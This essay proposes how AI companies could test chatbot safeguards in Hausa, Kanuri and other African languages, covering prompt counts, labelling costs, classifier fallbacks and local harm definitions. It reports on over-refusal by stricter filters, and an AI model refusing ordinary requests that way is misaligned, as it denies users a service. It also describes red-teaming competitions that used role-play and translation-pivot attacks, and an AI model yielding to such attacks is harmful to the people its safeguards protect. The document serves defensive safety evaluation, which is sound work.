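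In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the language pledge a massive step forward but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want evaluators who are independent of the companies. They argue that existing schemes for giving researchers access are useful but let companies select their own evaluators. They also want companies that test their own models to publish detailed results periodically and tell the communities that helped them what has improved.

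The Asia Group expects companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative. The OECD runs the reporting system and publishes the submissions, and according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the next review will draw on reports received by 1 September 2026, just over six months after the pledge. A company that wants to be taken seriously could include its Hausa results in its submission.

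A larger coalition followed in September 2026. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists 60 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, Data Science Nigeria and Masakhane, a network of African language-technology researchers. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of under-represented languages to use AI "in their own language and voice" within five years. Pollard's *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) reports that a secretariat will track what each signatory has promised, but the partners have not yet settled how the coalition will govern itself.

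The joint text, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, lists "reaching people safely" as an aim, which it explains as protecting privacy, consent and data sovereignty. It doesn't mention refusals, guard models or misuse. The omission matters more than it would in an ordinary data project because the coalition intends to make models fluent in languages where their poor fluency now prevents some harm.

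If a company's safety classifier takes text as input, the company has to transcribe speech before screening it, and a transcription error could hide a harmful request or create one that nobody made. A text benchmark in Hausa would not reveal these errors.

### If weak models do little harm, why hurry?

A company would need to test its model before postponing this work on the grounds that the model writes Kanuri too poorly to be much help to a criminal. In Yoruba, Qwen3 32B was too weak to be much help, but GPT-4o Mini was not.

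How much a model's answer helps someone also depends on what they could find elsewhere. In its brief on severe risks, the Frontier Model Forum recommends measuring "uplift", or how much more someone can do with a model than without it, and building a separate baseline for each language from web searches in that language. Someone who reads only Hausa finds far less technical material online than an English reader does, so even a mediocre answer in Hausa could help them a lot. It is hard to say how often this matters, since many of the people able to carry out a sophisticated attack presumably read English or French.

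Local conditions can similarly increase the risk. The Forum points out that in a country with few controls on access to biological materials, an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help.

The best response to the objection is to tie safety testing to fluency. Before each release, native speakers could ask the model 50 ordinary questions in Kanuri and judge whether it understood them. The company could put off the larger safety test until after the release only if the model understood less than a set share of the questions. That cut-off should be low, perhaps a quarter, because the danger seems to lie in partial fluency. Three speakers could label the 50 replies for $30 at TukaBench's rate of 20 cents per label.

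### Which of 7,000 languages

The Forum suggests tiers of coverage, since no company can test every language thoroughly. High-priority languages would get full coverage, additional languages basic coverage, and low-resource languages a "minimum safety floor" with some investment in research. Companies would choose the high-priority languages based on the number of speakers, the presence of people likely to misuse the model, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.

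The Forum doesn't assign any language to a tier or define the floor, and its criteria can conflict. Hausa has a strong case for the top tier because it has many speakers and armed groups operate in parts of its region. Kanuri has fewer speakers, but it belongs to a language family that few benchmarks cover, and people write it in two scripts. Both would rank lower if companies gave much weight to available resources.

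The Forum sensibly recommends including more languages when testing for attacks, because an attacker can pick any language, however few people use it. Safeguards may therefore be worth testing even in a language that is a low priority for ordinary quality testing.

The cost of labelling is a weak objection to testing in these languages. If a company tested 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests in one language and had three native speakers label each reply at 20 cents a label, it would pay $240. Testing the bare model and the finished product separately, as the Forum recommends, would double that to $480.

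| Languages tested | Labelling cost per release |
|---|---|
| Hausa and Kanuri | $960 |
| 30 African languages | $14,400 |
| All 7,000 languages | about $3.4 million |

These sums leave out writing the requests, recruiting and training people, and supervising the work, which could easily cost more than the labels. The bottom row is hypothetical, because most of the world's languages have too little text for a model to use them.

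Qualified people are hardest to find for the severe risks in the Forum's brief. Testing whether a Hausa answer would help someone make a biological weapon requires fluency in Hausa and expertise in biology, ideally in one person. Export controls may also limit who can see the test questions, and an outside translator or machine-translation service could leak them. A company might have to test mostly on less sensitive subjects such as fraud and keep a small, secure set of weapons questions. Poor results on fraud would be a strong warning that the weapons safeguards may also fail, but good results wouldn't prove that they work.

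### How many prompts a test needs

The 200 harmful requests come from a standard calculation. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in English and a company wants to know whether it does worse in Hausa. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two true refusal rates, the number of prompts needed in each language is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

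The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the rates were equal, the test would report a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of the chosen size four times in five. For refusal rates of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 prompts per language.

| Difference to detect | Prompts per language |
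|---|---|
| Refusal rates of 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| Refusal rates of 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| Refusal rates of 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| Attack success rates of 1% and 4% | about 420 |
| False refusal rates of 5% and 10% | about 430 |

A test with 14 prompts per language, as in *LSR*, would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%. A test with 200 harmless requests can distinguish a false refusal rate of 5% from one of 13%, but it can't reliably distinguish 5% from 10%.

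The formula treats the prompts in the two languages as independent. Using the same requests in both usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because the company can count how many replies changed between languages. Rewording a few requests many times increases it, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on the others.

A company that tests many languages also has to allow for chance findings. If it tests 20 languages at the 5% level and there are no real differences, it should expect one false alarm. The simplest correction, dividing the 5% by 20, raises the number of prompts required from about 200 to about 370.

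Detecting rare failures takes much larger tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 200 requests, its true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence). GPT-6 Astra scores 99.8% for safety on severe biology requests. To show that a model is as safe in Hausa, a company would need to test about 1,500 such requests in Hausa without a failure. Two hundred requests are therefore a reasonable minimum for fraud or harassment, but far too few for biological weapons.

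The same arithmetic limits how finely a company can break down its results. The Forum wants them separated by language, dialect or script, kind of harm, method of eliciting the reply and disagreement between raters. Covering ten kinds of harm with 200 prompts each would take 2,000 prompts, not counting any in Ajami. AfriGuard has about 500 harmful test prompts in Hausa, or roughly 50 for each of its ten categories if they are evenly spread. With 50 prompts, a company could detect only a large drop in refusals, such as from 90% to below 70%. It could still publish the breakdown with confidence intervals and follow up on any category that looks bad.

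No number of prompts corrects a judge that misreads the replies.

### A concrete minimum

A useful minimum evaluation for each language would combine the measurements that earlier studies usually reported one or two at a time. Most of the material needed to do this in Hausa already exists.

| What the company reports | Smallest useful test | Public material in Hausa | Public material in Kanuri |
|---|---|---|---|
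| Attack success and deflection rates | 200 harmful requests | AfriGuard, TukaBench | None found |
| False refusal rate | 200 harmless requests on similar topics | AfriGuard, TukaBench | None found |
| Accuracy of the LLM judge | 250 replies labelled by native speakers | TukaBench's check | None found |
| Guard's misses and false alarms | The same 400 requests | AfriGuard | None found |

Attack success, deflection and false refusal rates are hard to interpret separately, so the company should publish all three. It should also validate any LLM judge separately for each language before relying on it, as the Forum wants companies to do. If the judge agrees with human labels about 80% of the time, 250 labelled replies are enough to estimate that rate to within 5 points. For a single test of 400 replies, it might be simpler to have people label everything.

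The company should report its safety classifier's results at the threshold it applies to live traffic, and report misses and false alarms separately instead of combining them in a single F1 score.

Public prompts can end up in training data. The Forum warns that this is harder to detect in multilingual tests, because training on only the English original can still affect how a model responds to a translation. It recommends protecting test sets and renewing them regularly. A company could use AfriGuard to look for problems and a private test set, written by Hausa speakers, for the figures it publishes.

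A company should name the language variety and script when it reports test results. Its Hausa tests should also include informal spelling and text that mixes Hausa with English if its users write that way.

### When the guard fails

The company also needs a fallback for languages in which its safety classifier misses too much harmful content, because publishing a bad result doesn't protect anyone. It should decide in advance what counts as failure, for example recall more than 10 percentage points below its recall in English, because a bad result is most tempting to explain away just before a release.

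Lowering the guard's threshold is the quickest fix but often a bad one. There is good evidence that stricter filters can take a service away from the people they are supposed to protect. Training on corrected Hausa examples made HausaSafeLM's model refuse many more ordinary questions. A Hausa speaker using that model would be right to prefer the old safeguards or another company's chatbot.

False flags do less damage if flagged messages get a second check, either by translating them into English or by using a larger model that knows Hausa better. If the classifier hardly works in a language, the company would have to send every message in that language to the second check. That would be expensive for English but affordable for Kanuri, because there are so few Kanuri messages.

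The translation fallback needs its own test, particularly on urgent, harmless messages. Pollard reports a Gates Foundation warning that unrepresentative language data could lead a model to translate a pregnant Malawian woman's statement that her "water has broken" as "thrown away water". A classifier would probably not flag that translation as dangerous. But a safeguard meant to detect emergencies, such as one that directs suicidal users to help, could fail badly on a translation of this quality.

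How readily a classifier should refuse depends on the subject. Few people have an innocent need for detailed instructions on growing a pathogen, so wrongly blocking some of those requests in Kanuri does little harm. But wrongly refusing a question about medicine doses, pesticides or ransom payments can hurt someone. A company could therefore set a strict threshold for weapons in every language, including ones it has barely tested, and a much more lenient one for medicine.

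A company could also take Kanuri off its list of supported languages, but this would not reduce the risk, because the model will still answer in Kanuri if it can.

### A local model of testing

The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge shows how large numbers of people outside AI companies can help with safety testing. GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, supported the competition, which ran on the African data-science platform Zindi. Contestants looked for prompts that made language models behave unsafely. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, of which 4,216 became part of the final benchmark.

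The organisers first removed invalid submissions and near-duplicates, which stopped people from winning by rewording one prompt many times. Several LLM judges then scored each remaining attack on a 20-point scale, based on whether the attack was valid, whether the model had failed, whether the contestant had classified the attack correctly, and how original and culturally specific it was. An attack also had to work repeatedly under controlled conditions.

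| Language | Share of the benchmark | Approximate number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,410 |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 910 |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 590 |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 390 |
| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 160 |
| Amharic | 3.3% | 140 |
| Akan | 3.2% | 130 |

The benchmark has about 910 tests in Hausa, nearly three times as many as TukaBench's locally written requests, and they come from a wider group of writers. The most common kinds of harm are harmful instructions (14.5%) and illegal activity (13.0%), while unsafe medical advice makes up 7.7%. Role-play is the most frequent technique, at 12.9% of the benchmark, and only 6.5% of the tests use what GSMA calls a "translation pivot". That low share fits the finding that simple translation has become less useful to attackers, but the judges also rewarded originality, which gave contestants another reason to avoid obvious methods.

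The benchmark can't replace the minimum test, because it contains only attacks that worked. It would greatly exaggerate how often a model fails on ordinary harmful requests, and it can't measure over-refusal without added harmless requests. It is better suited to checking whether old failures persist in a new model. If 600 of the 910 Hausa attacks still work on the next version, the company learns that most of those failures remain, which a 90% refusal rate on simple requests would not reveal.

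GSMA doesn't describe any check by native speakers, so the benchmark also inherits the LLM judges' weaknesses. If the judges couldn't read a dangerous Hausa answer properly, the attack that produced it would have been dropped, and they might have counted a confused reply as a safety failure. At TukaBench's rate, three speakers could check all the Hausa tests for about $550.

An open competition also tends to reproduce the existing imbalance between languages. The eight languages in the table make up 95% of the benchmark, leaving about 210 tests for all other languages combined, and GSMA's list of top languages includes neither Kanuri nor Fulfulde. The organisers accepted only supported languages, and the results also depend on who hears about a contest and has the time and skills to enter. Separate prizes for languages with few entries would help, as would recruiting Kanuri speakers in Maiduguri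 or Diffa who have never entered a data-science contest and pairing them with people who have.

The Forum considers national AI safety institutes natural partners for testing in local languages, because they can bring together fluent experts and provide secure facilities for dangerous material. Kenya was the only African government in the joint exercise led by Singapore. Having Nigeria join the next round would be an obvious way to add Hausa.

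### Who decides what counts as harm

All of these measurements depend on someone labelling requests as harmful or harmless, and it is fair to question whether a company in San Francisco should decide that for people in Kano. An outsider could easily mislabel requests that contain words such as *takfir* or *hijrah*. The Forum accepts that what counts as harmful varies with local laws, institutions and social norms, and concludes that companies may have to adapt their tests, not just translate them.

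Bhatia and colleagues want local experts, speakers and likely users to help design the tests and run some of them. They describe an Indian example, Samiksha, which Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project created with community health workers. The workers contributed the terms people use for health problems and their preferences for answer length. Those details have little to do with ideology, and a company would probably not have found them by translating an American benchmark.

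Handing the whole decision to the local community would not work well because its members disagree. A cleric, a trader who pays taxes to an armed group under duress, and a woman who escaped from such a group may each define incitement differently. Officials may want the definition to include criticism of the army. Hausa speakers also live under different laws in Nigeria and Niger, so even a definition that a panel agreed on might suit only one country.

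A workable compromise would let companies set the rules everywhere for a short list of severe harms, such as helping with mass-casualty weapons or the sexual abuse of children. Panels of local people would help write the rules for contested subjects, including religious speech and conflict reporting, and the company would publish those rules in the languages concerned. Safety classifiers that take a written policy as input could apply them without retraining. The company would still make the final decision, which is uncomfortable, but it would have to explain publicly why it had overruled a panel.

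Panel members would also need a reason to take part more than once. Bhatia and colleagues cite Trust & Safety Foundation research that found civil-society groups distrust technology companies because the companies consult them infrequently, communicate poorly and don't follow through. Companies would repeat that pattern if they convened a panel once before a product launch and never told its members what happened to their advice.

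### Reporting a failure in Hausa or Kanuri

Even good tests miss problems that users later find, so users need a way to report them. Someone who receives a dangerous answer in Hausa should be able to report it in Hausa and get a reply from someone who reads Hausa. For Kanuri, a company could also accept reports in Hausa, which many Kanuri speakers know, and take voice messages from people who rarely write either language.

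The reporting channel should also be open to people who never used the chatbot, such as the target of a scam or a teacher who sees a pupil's conversation. Local organisations could pass on reports for people who don't want to contact a foreign company directly. Reports shouldn't require a name or location, because records of such conversations can put people in danger around Lake Chad.

Companies could publish the number of reports in each language, how long they took to answer, and how many led to a change. Ten Kanuri reports in a year might mean that little goes wrong or that few people know the reporting channel exists. To find out which, the company could ask a few Kanuri speakers to submit test reports and see whether anyone replies.
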